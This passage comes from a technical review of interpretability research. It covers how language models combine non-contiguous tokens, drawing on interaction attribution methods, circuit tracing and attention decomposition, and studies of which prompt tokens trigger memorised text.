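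The Shapley values showed that both occurrences of "trolley" pushed the model towards the wrong answer. SPEX found that "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley" also had a four-way effect in the same direction. The words are far apart, so this is a joint effect from a non-contiguous subset. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the original problem. The interaction is consistent with this, but it doesn't show where the model learned the pattern.

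A negative interaction between two tokens means that their effects overlap if each token increases the score, but that they reinforce each other if each decreases it, so we can't tell from the sign alone whether the tokens are redundant.

Kang and colleagues tested one of these explanations by changing the text. For a small Llama model, SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the puzzle's last sentence, which says that the reader hasn't stretched and might strain a muscle. Removing the sentence raised the model's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%. This confirms that the sentence lowered accuracy overall, but it doesn't show that any particular words in it interacted.

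*Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) proposes stricter standards for testing explanation methods. Researchers would test them on dozens of varied tasks, including some with known correct explanations, and experts would review the results without knowing which are real and which are controls. The paper cites SPEX, which Yu helped develop, as a method that has difficulty meeting some of these standards.

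### Learning the interactions with decision trees

SPEX needs tens of thousands of model calls to explain one output. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces this number by also assuming that important interactions are hierarchical. If three words have a strong joint effect, some of the pairs and single words among them should have strong effects too.

They checked this assumption on film reviews and image captions. They took the subsets with the largest coefficients that SPEX found and removed one word or image patch at a time from each. More than 80% of the resulting smaller subsets also had coefficients among the largest. The check used a review classifier and an image-text model, so it doesn't directly show that next-token predictions are hierarchical.

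ProxySPEX runs the model on random masks, then trains a proxy, a set of boosted decision trees, to predict the model's output from which words are visible. Each tree makes a series of checks, such as whether "never" is visible and then, depending on the result, whether "fails" is visible. Words checked along the same path represent a possible interaction. Training adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. ProxySPEX then converts the trees into the same kind of formula that SPEX uses and keeps the largest coefficients. Around 200 were enough in the two tasks where Butler and colleagues checked. A final step adjusts these coefficients to fit the model's outputs more closely, if doing so improves accuracy.

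The experiments used reviews and DROP paragraphs of 256 to 512 words, HotpotQA contexts of 64 to 128 sentences, and captioned images with a combined 60 to 85 words and image patches. They made α·n·log₂ n model calls, with α between 2 and 8, which is about 4,900 to 19,700 calls for a 300-word text (n = 300). Across the datasets, ProxySPEX was about 15 to 25% more faithful on average than a LASSO fit without interactions. On reviews and captioned images, it matched SPEX's faithfulness with about a tenth of the calls. With that few calls, SPEX often did worse than LASSO.

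The savings depend on the hierarchy. The idealised double negative has a large pair coefficient but no single-word effects, so testing for either word first doesn't improve a tree's predictions. Since the training algorithm chooses each test for its immediate benefit, it may never test the two words together. Butler and colleagues found the same weakness in a simulation with ten interactions of five inputs each and no smaller effects. Real double negatives are probably easier to find, because "never" and "fails" usually have some effect on their own.

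Another problem, raised by Thies and colleagues, is that ProxySPEX measures interactions in the trees, which may differ from those in the model. Their method, ProxySHAP, also fits trees but can then estimate the interactions in the trees' errors and add them as a correction. Across 54 datasets, it had lower error than ProxySPEX with both few and many model calls.

The correction is less reliable for larger groups of tokens. For interactions of up to k tokens among n, Thies and colleagues advise using it only when the number of model calls is well above nᵏ⁻¹, except in very small problems. With 1,000 tokens, this means far more than 1,000 calls for pairs and far more than a million for triples. Without the correction, we have to rely on the trees being accurate.

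*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) found that a small number of interactions in language models were much stronger than the rest, which is more evidence that few interactions matter. But it says that calculating them takes exponentially many runs in the worst case. If many weak interactions matter together, neither SPEX nor ProxySPEX is likely to recover them all.

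### Different ways of removing tokens give different answers

All these methods depend on how we remove tokens. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested how much this choice changes the evaluation of an explanation. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest attention or gradient scores and either deleted the others or replaced them with tokens from other texts. An explanation's win rate is the share of 50 random selections of the same size that it beats.

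In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a score of 0.78 for positive sentiment, compared with 0.50 for an empty review. Keeping only "gorgeous" and "seductive" gives a score of 0.72, which preserves 79% of the 0.28 difference and beats 92% of random selections. Replacing the other words instead of deleting them preserves only 39% of the difference and beats 68% of random selections.

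Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models on four tasks, removing tokens by either deletion or replacement. The choice of method made the largest difference for a Llama model judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its attention scores had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion but 42.6% with replacement. For the same model on long film reviews, replacement gave the higher win rate, 91.8% against 71.3%. Deletion leaves only fragments of a long review, whereas replacement keeps its original length. In five of the 28 combinations of model and task, changing the method moved the attention scores' win rate across the researchers' 55% threshold for positive evidence.

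With deletion, 18 of 56 sets of scores did worse than random selection. Some win rates were just below 50%, which could happen by chance, but GPT-2's gradient scores beat random selection in only 29.5% of comparisons on the sentence task. Most of the failures involved gradients, which tended to give high scores to function words at the start of a sentence. Agreement with human explanations did not predict the win rate, with correlations below 0.04 in the three models tested. This weakens the case for judging greedy subsets or SPEX interactions by human labels.

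An explanation can also do better in an evaluation only because it keeps more words. Some tests keep each word with a probability equal to its score, to avoid choosing a cut-off. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method with higher average scores then keeps more text, which may improve its result. They correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a single power, chosen for each method so that all methods keep the same expected share of words. For example, if a method gives every word a score of 0.25, taking the square root raises the expected share it keeps from a quarter to a half.

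With this correction, Huang and Chan tested several methods on Llama and Mistral models. Their own method, which combines gradients and attention, did well at finding words whose removal changes the output. No method was consistently best at finding words sufficient to preserve the output. Both results are based on scores for single words, so they don't measure how well the methods find interactions.

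Huang and Chan also separate two effects of removing a word. In one version of their test, the model recalculates its attention weights after the removal, so other words can receive more attention. In the other, the model keeps the weights from the original text and loses only the removed word's information. The difference matters when tokens compete for attention, as in the four-string counterexample.

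Testing a likely interaction directly takes much less compute than searching for one. Testing a pair takes four runs, and the rest of the text stays visible in all of them, whereas random masking hides about half of it. Repeating the test with a different way of removing tokens takes only three more runs, because the run with nothing removed can be reused. The test can still miss tokens whose effects overlap, because if a third token is enough on its own to produce the prediction, the measured interaction between the pair will be zero.

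## What do the model's internal computations show?

Removing tokens can show that a prediction depends on them, but we have to look inside the model to see how it combines them. We can start with the attention weights, which an attention map displays as a grid, with a row for each position and a column for each position it can attend to. However, a large weight doesn't prove that the model used the token at that position.

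An attention head's output depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the start token, whose value changes no logit, and 10% to "keys", which would raise the logit of "are" by 20 if it got all the attention. "Keys" then raises the logit by 2, although an attention map shows only a weak link to it. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) therefore scores heads by how much their output contributes towards the answer. This score reduces to one based on attention alone if a head would produce the same output whichever position it attended to.

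A bigger problem is that after the first layer, the vector at each position also contains information from other positions. A head in a later layer that attends to "cabinet" may be retrieving the information that "keys" is plural, which an earlier head copied there.

### Positions that lose their own tokens

The original token sometimes becomes hard to find in the vector at its own position. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) studies words and names made of several tokens. For example, Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which is related in meaning to the whole word.

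For every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, researchers trained separate probes that use the vector at one position to predict the current token, each of the three tokens before it, and the next token. They then tested the probes on thousands of factual prompts that the models completed correctly. At the last token of a name, such as "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes' accuracy on the current and preceding tokens fell sharply within the first few layers. It didn't fall this way at "Star" or at other kinds of tokens. The same pattern appeared for names in Wikipedia articles and for ordinary words split into several tokens.

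Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model overwrites the separate tokens with a representation of the whole name. A later head that attends to "Wars" would then retrieve information about the films, not about wars. The probes are linear, so the tokens they fail to recover may still be encoded in a form that linear probes can't read. The effect is also an average. When the researchers used it to pick out names and split words in new text, they found fewer than 2%.

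### Changing vectors inside the model

Activation patching tests which information a model uses by copying an internal vector from one run into another. Suppose we run a model on "The keys to the old cabinet" and on "The key to the old cabinet". We save the vector at "key" after layer 5 of the second run and insert it at "keys" after the same layer of the first. If the prediction changes from "are" to "is", later layers were still using that position to determine whether the subject is singular or plural. If patching after layer 15 has no effect, the model has probably already moved the information elsewhere, and an attention map of the later layers would be misleading.

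Deleting "keys" from the input can't separate these cases because it removes the information from every layer. But Franco and Crovella (2024) point out in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* that patching takes a lot of time, usually needs a second set of prompts, and can miss alternative routes through the model. Other heads may also compensate for a change, which makes the original route seem less important than it was.

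### Attribution graphs

Patching works best when researchers already suspect a particular position or head. In March 2025, Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues), which describes a method that starts from a single prediction and traces it back through the model.

The method begins with the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Their neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to many unrelated things. The researchers train a substitute, called a cross-layer transcoder, made of a much larger number of units called features. Only a few features are active at any position, and many respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital" or a discussion of basketball. If xₗ is the vector entering layer l, the features' activities aₗ and the substitute's output ŷₗ are

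aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)  and  ŷₗ = Σₘ Dₘₗ aₘ, for all m up to l.

E and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets every activity below a threshold to zero. A feature reads from one layer but can write to all later ones. Training rewards the transcoder for reproducing the outputs of the original feed-forward layers and penalises it for having many active features. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which 235 on average were active at each token.

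For each prompt, the researchers make two adjustments. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the original layer's, and they fix the attention weights at the values they had in the original run. They also fix the factors that rescale vectors between layers. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, and a feature's input is now a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. An attribution graph draws each contribution as an arrow:

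contribution of s to t = (activity of s) × (connection from s to t).

The graph for even a short prompt can contain millions of arrows. The researchers therefore prune it, typically removing 90% of its nodes and losing about 20% of the behaviour it explains. They then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used this method to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model could have memorised a similar sentence, or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

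In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas. Features for "capital" activate others that promote the names of capitals in general. The Texas and capital-promoting features both raise the logit of "Austin", partly through features specific to that word. Arrows also run directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route. In the graph, "capital" determines the kind of answer and "Dallas" determines the state, even though four words separate them.

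The researchers tested this in the original model by pushing groups of features to a negative multiple of their normal activity.

| Change | Effect on other features | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| inhibit "Dallas" | Texas features weaken; capital-promoting features hardly change | other state capitals |
| inhibit "capital" | capital-promoting features weaken; Texas features hardly change | "Austin" features weaken |
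| inhibit the capital-promoting features | "Austin" features weaken | words that aren't capitals |
| replace Texas features with California features | – | "Sacramento" |

The California features came from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The swap is the strongest evidence for the two-step route, because the model gave the capital of California even though the prompt still contained "Dallas". Swaps with places that aren't US states sometimes had to be stronger to change the answer.

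These tests show that two separated words contribute to one prediction. They don't show that the two words are sufficient for it, because pruning the graph removes weaker contributions. They also don't measure an interaction between the words, which would require inhibiting both together as well as separately. Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic because the procedure holds certain layers fixed, so Lindsey and colleagues regard changes in the model's actual output as the best evidence.

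A position's token can reveal little about what the model stores there. In another example, the model was asked for a rhyming couplet and continued "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break between the two lines. Suppressing them there and adding a feature for "green" changed the last word of the second line, but the same intervention at other positions had no effect. On an attention map, a head that retrieved the planned rhyme would appear to be attending to a line break.

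### What fixed attention leaves out

The method holds the attention weights fixed, so it shows what information moves between positions but not why the model moved it. In the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which a smaller model completes with "DAG", "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly by directing attention to the others. Their experiments would also miss this effect, because the researchers kept attention fixed when they changed the features.

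Sometimes the whole explanation for a prediction is why the model attends to a particular earlier token. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph shows only that this prediction came from the earlier "Sally", and omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt".

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to include attention. They described the vector at each position as a sum of features, plus a constant bias and an error. An attention score multiplies the vector at the position that attends (the query side) by the vector at the position it attends to (the key side), so it splits into one term for every pair of features:

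score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms for bias and error.

Here aᵢ and uᵢ are the activity and vector of feature i on the query side, bⱼ and vⱼ are the same for feature j on the key side, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term is zero if either feature is inactive, so its contribution to the attention score is purely a joint effect of information at two positions.

The researchers also needed to know which attention heads carried each arrow. The number of possible routes through the heads between two features grows exponentially with the number of layers separating them. The researchers avoided this problem by using features from every layer, so that each arrow crosses only one layer of heads. With this method, however, contributions through the feed-forward layers are no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only for the prompt under study.

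For "Aunt Sally", the important heads responded both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" from only the attention calculation, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. In a variant with "Aunt Mary Sue", a match on "Mary" and a match on names of aunts or uncles contributed to the score separately. This resembles the induction heads that D'Angelo and colleagues analysed, where each matching token adds its own amount, except that one match here is between categories of words.

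### How a model checks the colour of a banana

Kamath and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered "Yes", and "No" when they replaced "yellow" with "red". They expected the model to work out the colour of a banana and compare it with the colour in the question, but found no clear evidence of this.

Instead, a feature for plausible properties led to "Yes", and a feature for statements that don't fit led to "No". Both features received strong input from "banana", and the differences in that input didn't explain why only one was active. One group of heads, the "concordance heads", carried the information in the yellow prompt, and a different group, the "discordance heads", carried it in the red prompt.

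The attention scores explained the difference. Pairing "yellow" with "banana" raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads, while pairing "red" with "banana" did the reverse. The heads therefore compare the two words through their attention scores. The output of whichever group attends to "banana" then indicates, at the colour word, whether the two words match.

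To test this, the researchers weakened one "yellow" feature in the yellow prompt and added one "red" feature, only in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of a single head could also change the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" required a stronger intervention, perhaps because several concordance heads check different aspects of a statement, while one discordance head can rule it out. The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

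This is strong evidence that separated words act jointly. The correct answers would be reversed for a strawberry, so neither the colour nor the fruit favours "Yes" by itself. The four combinations have the same structure as Shlegeris's four strings, which no sum of separate effects can predict. Here the joint effect arises within each attention score, whereas his construction relied on tokens competing for attention.

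The method doesn't automatically account for that competition. In his example, C has the same score whether or not it gets the attention, so splitting the score into features wouldn't explain why the attention differs. Kamath and colleagues could look for such effects by inspecting the scores at other positions, but had no automatic way to find the important ones.

### One pattern spread over several heads

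To change the answer in the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the researchers had to alter 3 to 10% of the model's heads. When they held the attention of all the other heads fixed, they needed to alter fewer than half as many. They suspect that some heads normally compensate when others stop attending. Some attention patterns may also be spread over several heads, so no single head's map shows them clearly.

Jermyn and colleagues trained features that could each use a weighted mixture of the heads in one layer, then restricted each feature to a single head. The restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reproduce the layer's output equally well, and its features linked more pairs of seemingly unrelated tokens. In another experiment, letting features span two layers cut the number active at a time to about half of what separate sets for each layer needed. They describe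 these results as preliminary.

In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced whole attention layers in Pythia-160M with narrow attention units. They trained about 6,000 units to reproduce the output of each layer's 12 heads, with 64 units active at a time. About a quarter of the units corresponded to several original heads. One unit, which was split almost equally between two induction heads in the same layer, predicts "you" when the current word, such as "thank", came before "you" earlier in the text. The division into units depends partly on the training method, so a different method could give a different fraction.

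The units can also separate the different kinds of information the model retrieves from the same token. For "36+62=" in Llama-3.1-8B, three units retrieved information from "36". One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, one to final digits from 4 to 6, and one to final digits from 6 to 8. Only 36 fits all three. An attention map would show three links to 36 without these differences.

### Tracing attention in the original model

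In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace attention without training a replacement. Their method, ACC++, starts from a head that attends strongly from one position to another. It splits the vectors at those positions into contributions from earlier parts of the model, then splits each contribution along the directions the head's query–key matrix responds to. It removes the most influential pieces one by one until the attention weight falls below a threshold, then repeats the process for the earlier heads that produced those pieces.

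ACC++ recalculates the softmax after each removal, so it accounts for competition between tokens. This makes the graphs much smaller. In Gemma-2 2B, graphs for prompts about which of two people received something had an average of 215 connections, compared with 7,086 for an earlier version that used only the scores before the softmax.

When Gemma-2 2B completed the Dallas prompt, the trace showed attention heads moving information about "state" to "containing", which lies between "capital" and "Dallas", and then matching "containing" with "Dallas". The words in between may therefore help to route the information, which a graph with fixed attention can't show. However, the models differ, and another language model wrote the descriptions of the signals. In a larger test, such descriptions fitted the text better than chance for 63% of the traced signals in GPT-2 but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

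Other recent tools are also meant to explain why attention goes to particular positions. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, divide a head's queries and keys into a few interpretable components, such as categories of meaning. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced a public tool that combines transcoders with the attention units of He and colleagues. It produces graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, including one for the Dallas prompt, and lists the pairs of features that made each unit attend where it did.

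### How reliable are the graphs?

A transcoder only approximates the original layers. Without the error terms, the best transcoder for an 18-layer model predicted the same top token as the original model in 50% of cases. This test used prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easier predictions would probably match more often. With the error terms, the outputs match exactly by construction, so the match doesn't show that the transcoder and the original layers work in the same way.

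Making the same change in both models and comparing the effects is a better test. One layer after the change, the effects had similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but they differed more in later layers. An explanation may therefore be right about a feature's immediate effects but wrong about a long chain of steps.

Newer transcoders have improved the graphs only modestly. The replacement score, a common measure, is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that passes through features and avoids error terms. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a transcoder with one limit on active features shared among all layers scored 0.04 higher than one with a separate limit for each layer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that the score measures how well a transcoder reproduces individual layers, and that researchers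 should also check whether the full replacement makes the same predictions as the original model. It also concludes that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If so, there may be less need to train millions of new features than it seemed, although Ameisen and colleagues found that their features gave much better results than neurons.

The published examples are also a selected sample. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their successes. Even a mechanism the model really uses on one prompt may not carry over to a similar one. Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 used different circuits for the same task depending on the order of two names.

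Researchers can also mislabel features. Ameisen and colleagues report many mistakes in labelling features for addition, even though the task is simple enough that they could check every case. For example, they thought a feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was for any sum that ends in 5. Features for predicting a word can also be narrower than their labels suggest. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active in all of them. A group labelled "say during" would therefore combine features that the model uses in different contexts.

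### Training models that are easier to trace

Some researchers change the model so that it has fewer connections to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training of GPT-2 that sets most attention links to zero. We can then be certain that a head ignored a position, which we can't be with ordinary softmax attention. To account for 90% of the attributed influence, the researchers needed on average 16.1 times fewer links between positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original GPT-2. In one example, five heads were enough, compared with more than forty in the original. But the extra training may have changed how the model makes its predictions, so the smaller graph doesn't show that the original GPT-2 used only those links.

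*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) trains models from the start with most of their parameters at zero. On a set of simple tasks, the smallest circuits that could perform them were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar prediction loss. Disabling only those circuits severely impaired performance, so they were necessary as well as sufficient. The researchers also trained sparse models together with linear maps to and from an existing ordinary model, which could help explain models already in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, lists unstable training and difficulty scaling as the main drawbacks of sparse weights.

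Sparse models have so few connections that researchers can try to explain them one at a time. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that this works for a substantial fraction of the non-zero parameters in sparse models, and far less often in an ordinary model. According to Lin and colleagues, the researchers set one parameter to zero, measure how the predictions change across many texts, and try to write a short program that predicts when the parameter matters. This comes closer to Shlegeris's standard of understanding a weight without looking up the others, although the researchers still need data to learn what the weight does.

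## Which tokens trigger text a model has memorised?

Language models can reproduce some passages of their training text word for word. Researchers usually test this by prompting a model with the beginning of a passage, generating the most probable token at each step, and checking whether the output matches the rest. The prompt is contiguous, but a correct completion doesn't show that the model needed all of it. If a few distinctive words are enough to identify the passage, recall may depend on a non-contiguous subset of the prompt.

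### Recalling random strings

Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, concluded that models can often recall a memorised token from a small part of the context. They trained models to memorise random strings of up to 1,024 letters. To test recall of a letter, they kept the last few letters just before it and replaced all earlier ones with random letters from the same alphabet. With a 26-letter alphabet, a model with 1 billion parameters eventually recalled nearly every letter from a preceding run shorter than 5 to 10% of the string.

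Every subset they tested this way was a suffix, so the result provides no evidence about gaps. It may also simply reflect that three letters are usually enough to identify one place in the string. In 1,024 random letters from a 26-letter alphabet, a given pair of letters occurs about 1.5 times by chance and a given triple only 0.06 times. With a two-letter alphabet, even a given run of ten letters occurs about once. The models did need longer runs for smaller alphabets, and they took longer to memorise those strings.

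The earlier letters still mattered, though not individually. Recall fell sharply when Speicher and colleagues deleted them all, and also fell when they replaced them with one repeated letter. The model apparently needed the earlier text to identify what kind of string it was continuing. GPT-2 and OPT, older models that encode each token's absolute position, did not need this text as long as the remaining letters kept their original positions.

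### Rare words as cues

*Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) looked for cues in ordinary text. The researchers tested GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model, on 13,450 paragraphs of 100 tokens from its training data. Given the first 50 tokens of each paragraph, the model reproduced the other 50 exactly for 442 paragraphs. The researchers then replaced one prompt token at a time with a random one and counted how many tokens the model got right before its first mistake. In a newsletter sign-up text, replacing "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prompt, cut this count from 50 to 5.

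The count stops at the first wrong token, even if the model then returns to the memorised text, so it can overstate how much a change to the prompt disrupts memorised text. One passage continued with "three actions in your inbox every week". After its prompt was changed, the model wrote "03 in your inbox every week" and then reproduced about 30 more words exactly, but the score was still zero.

On average, tokens near the end of the prompt had the most effect, and memorised paragraphs were harder to disrupt than non-memorised ones. Memorised paragraphs may contain several cues that can substitute for one another. Changing one token at a time would miss such cues, just as leave-one-out misses redundant tokens.

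Stoehr and colleagues also found an attention head that attended mainly to the rarest tokens in the prompt. The correlation between its attention and the tokens' frequency rank was −0.97. They suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare words as a signature to look up the rest. Rare words are usually scattered, so the model would be recalling the paragraph from a non-contiguous subset of its tokens. But many other parts of the model were involved in memorisation, and activation patching identified different parts.

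Morris and colleagues also linked memorisation to rare words. They trained a 20-million-parameter model on 65,536 passages of mostly English text, more than it could store. The passages with the rarest words were typically the most memorised, and 17 of the 20 most memorised passages contained text in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew.

This doesn't show that the rare words served as cues. The measure is the number of bits saved in encoding a passage. Japanese text is very surprising in a mostly English dataset, so it offers more bits to save, whichever tokens trigger recall.

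### Counting the tokens that fix a continuation

*Understanding Memorization in Large Language Models* (Álvarez Lucendo, 2026), a master's thesis at TU Delft and EPFL, tests the role of cues more directly. The hypothesis is that a model memorises a sequence faster when the tokens that identify the continuation are easier to find. This would explain the earlier finding that longer prompts bring back more memorised text, because longer prompts are more likely to contain an identifying token.

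One of the thesis's measures is K-arity, the number of prompt tokens that a model must consult together to determine the continuation. A dataset has K-arity K if every token xₜ in the continuations follows a rule

xₜ = F(t, x at φ₁(t), …, x at φ_K(t)),

where φ₁(t) to φ_K(t) are K different positions in the prompt, and no smaller selection from those K tokens is enough.

For example, suppose a model has to memorise four sequences, each with a colour and an animal somewhere in the prompt:

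| Tokens in the prompt | Continuation when K = 1 | Continuation when K = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| red … fox | north | north |
| red … owl | south | south |
| blue … fox | north | south |
| blue … owl | south | north |

When K = 1, the model can predict the direction from the animal alone. When K = 2, "fox" leads to "north" in one sequence and "south" in another, and so does "owl". The colours are equally uninformative on their own, so the model has to use both the colour and the animal.

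The K = 2 column has the same structure as Shlegeris's four strings, so the two words have to act jointly. Not every dataset with K = 2 requires this. If only "red … fox" led to "north" and the other three combinations led to "south", a model would still need both words, but it could add one point for "red" and one for "fox" and answer "north" only when the total is two. K-arity therefore measures how many tokens are required, but not how they interact.

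### Where the cue is

The thesis also ranks datasets by where a model has to look for the cue. These conditioning levels all make use of the position of the token being predicted. They differ in what else determines that token:

- **Level 0:** the previous token.
- **Level 1:** the previous token and a prompt token at a fixed position, such as the fifth.
- **Level 2:** the previous token and an earlier token whose position changes from one prediction to the next.

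Álvarez Lucendo generated datasets for each level, with 6,000 sequences of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100. The first 50 tokens were random. The other 50 came from a lookup table that assigned a random token to each combination of cues when it first occurred and reused that token afterwards. Small GPT-2-style transformers, with 6 million or 24 million parameters, learned to predict only the second half of each sequence. A sequence counted as memorised only if the model reproduced all 50 tokens in that half.

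Both models memorised Level 0 fastest, then Level 1, then Level 2, and this order stayed the same for 500 to 24,000 sequences. In a separate experiment on K-arity, datasets with K = 1 took the fewest training steps, followed by K = 2 and K = 3.

The difference between Levels 1 and 2 disappeared when the vocabulary grew to 10,000, and both took about 2,300 steps. Álvarez Lucendo argues that this is because a single token then identifies most sequences. With 6,000 sequences, each shares its token at a given prompt position with only 0.6 others on average, so the model no longer has to find one particular cue.

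### Distinctive tokens or more information?

Another experiment used five datasets in which every prompt contained exactly 240 bits of information. The prompts ranged from 120 tokens with a vocabulary of 4 to 24 tokens with a vocabulary of 1,024. The continuations were the same length and equally random in all five datasets. The model memorised the datasets with larger vocabularies faster, even though their prompts were shorter.

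Two tokens from the vocabulary of 1,024 are as distinctive as ten from the vocabulary of 4, because 1,024² = 4¹⁰. With the larger vocabulary, the model therefore has far fewer tokens to combine. Álvarez Lucendo uses the same idea to explain why models memorised Wikipedia passages faster than random sequences from a vocabulary of 10, but more slowly than random sequences from a vocabulary of 1,000 or 10,000.

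A result from Speicher and colleagues is harder to explain this way. They made random strings in which the next token was easier to predict from a short run of preceding tokens, and found that this alone didn't make the strings easier to memorise.

The levels also differ in how much a model has to store, which could explain much of their order. At Level 0, the last prompt token determines the first token of the continuation, which determines the next, and so on. With a vocabulary of 100, there are at most 100 continuations, however many sequences the dataset contains. At Level 1, the continuation depends on two prompt tokens. There are 10,000 possible pairs, and 6,000 random prompts would contain about 4,500 of them. This may be why the time needed for Level 0 hardly changed as the number of sequences grew, while the time for Level 1 increased.

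The same problem affects K-arity. With 6,000 sequences and a vocabulary of 100, the lookup table has at most 100 entries for each position in the continuation when K = 1, about 4,500 when K = 2, and nearly 6,000 when K = 3. Comparing K = 2 with K = 3 therefore gives better evidence that combining more tokens is difficult than comparing K = 1 with K = 2. A fairer test of K = 1 against K = 2 would compare one cue with 100 possible values to two cues with 10 possible values each, so that both cases have 100 combinations.

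Álvarez Lucendo checked simpler statistics. The frequencies of single tokens were nearly the same at all conditioning levels, but three-token sequences were much more varied at the higher levels. Álvarez Lucendo acknowledges that this variety and the conditioning level are closely related in these datasets.

### What the attention patterns show

In one-layer models, the attention patterns closely matched the rules. A Level 1 model attended mainly to the position of its cue. Level 2 models attended either to a position that moved with the prediction or to positions at regular intervals, depending on the rule. In a model with several layers, only the first layer showed a pattern this clear. But attention patterns in later layers are harder to interpret, so this doesn't prove that the first layer contributes most to the predictions. Álvarez Lucendo notes this and adds that establishing what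 causes the predictions would require ablating heads.

The patterns became less clear as K increased. With K = 1, attention to the cue peaked at about 0.60. With K = 2, it was split between two cues and peaked at about 0.16. With K = 3, it was noisy, and the model seemed to use other tokens as well. The thesis attributes this to several cues having to share a head's attention. That can't be the whole explanation, because the one-layer model has eight heads, each of which could attend to a different cue.

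A model may also not need to find the intended cues. With 6,000 sequences and 100 possible tokens, any three prompt tokens almost always identify the sequence. A model can therefore memorise a dataset with K = 3 by recognising each sequence from three tokens other than the intended cues. K-arity describes the rule that generated the data, and a trained model may follow a different rule.

### No effect in natural language

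Álvarez Lucendo then tried to change the cues in Wikipedia text. In one dataset, the token at a fixed position in the prompt was unique to each passage, and another dataset had no such position. The model memorised both at nearly the same rate. Translating the prompts made little difference, and neither did adding a unique identifier to the translated prompts.

A final comparison used 100 passages about US politics, each with nine paraphrases. The model memorised this set at about the same rate as 1,000 unrelated passages, which suggests that similar meanings did not make passages harder to tell apart.

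The thesis attributes these results to the redundancy of natural language. A prompt contains names, unusual words and many other cues, so adding or removing one changes little. Consistent with this, the model's attention was spread over many positions and didn't concentrate on the inserted identifier. But Álvarez Lucendo acknowledges that the results would look the same if the hypothesis were wrong for natural language. One way to decide between these explanations would be to keep deleting parts of the prompt until only a few possible cues remain, then test whether they are enough for recall.

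### Learning a passage from altered copies

Gaps can also occur in the training data. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, tested whether a model memorises a passage better after seeing inexact copies of it. They generated 100-token passages and inserted each into a book with nine altered copies. They trained existing models on the books and measured how well the models' predictions distinguished the inserted passages from similar ones the models hadn't seen.

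The table shows how much an altered copy adds to memorisation in GPT-Neo 1.3B, measured in exact copies. A value of 0.65 means that one altered copy adds as much as 0.65 exact copies.

| Change to each copy | Value in exact copies |
|---|---|
| replace 10 of the 100 tokens | 0.65 |
| replace 50 of the 100 tokens | 0.19 |
| insert 1 random token after every 20 tokens | 0.83 |
| insert 10 random tokens after every 20 tokens | 0.70 |
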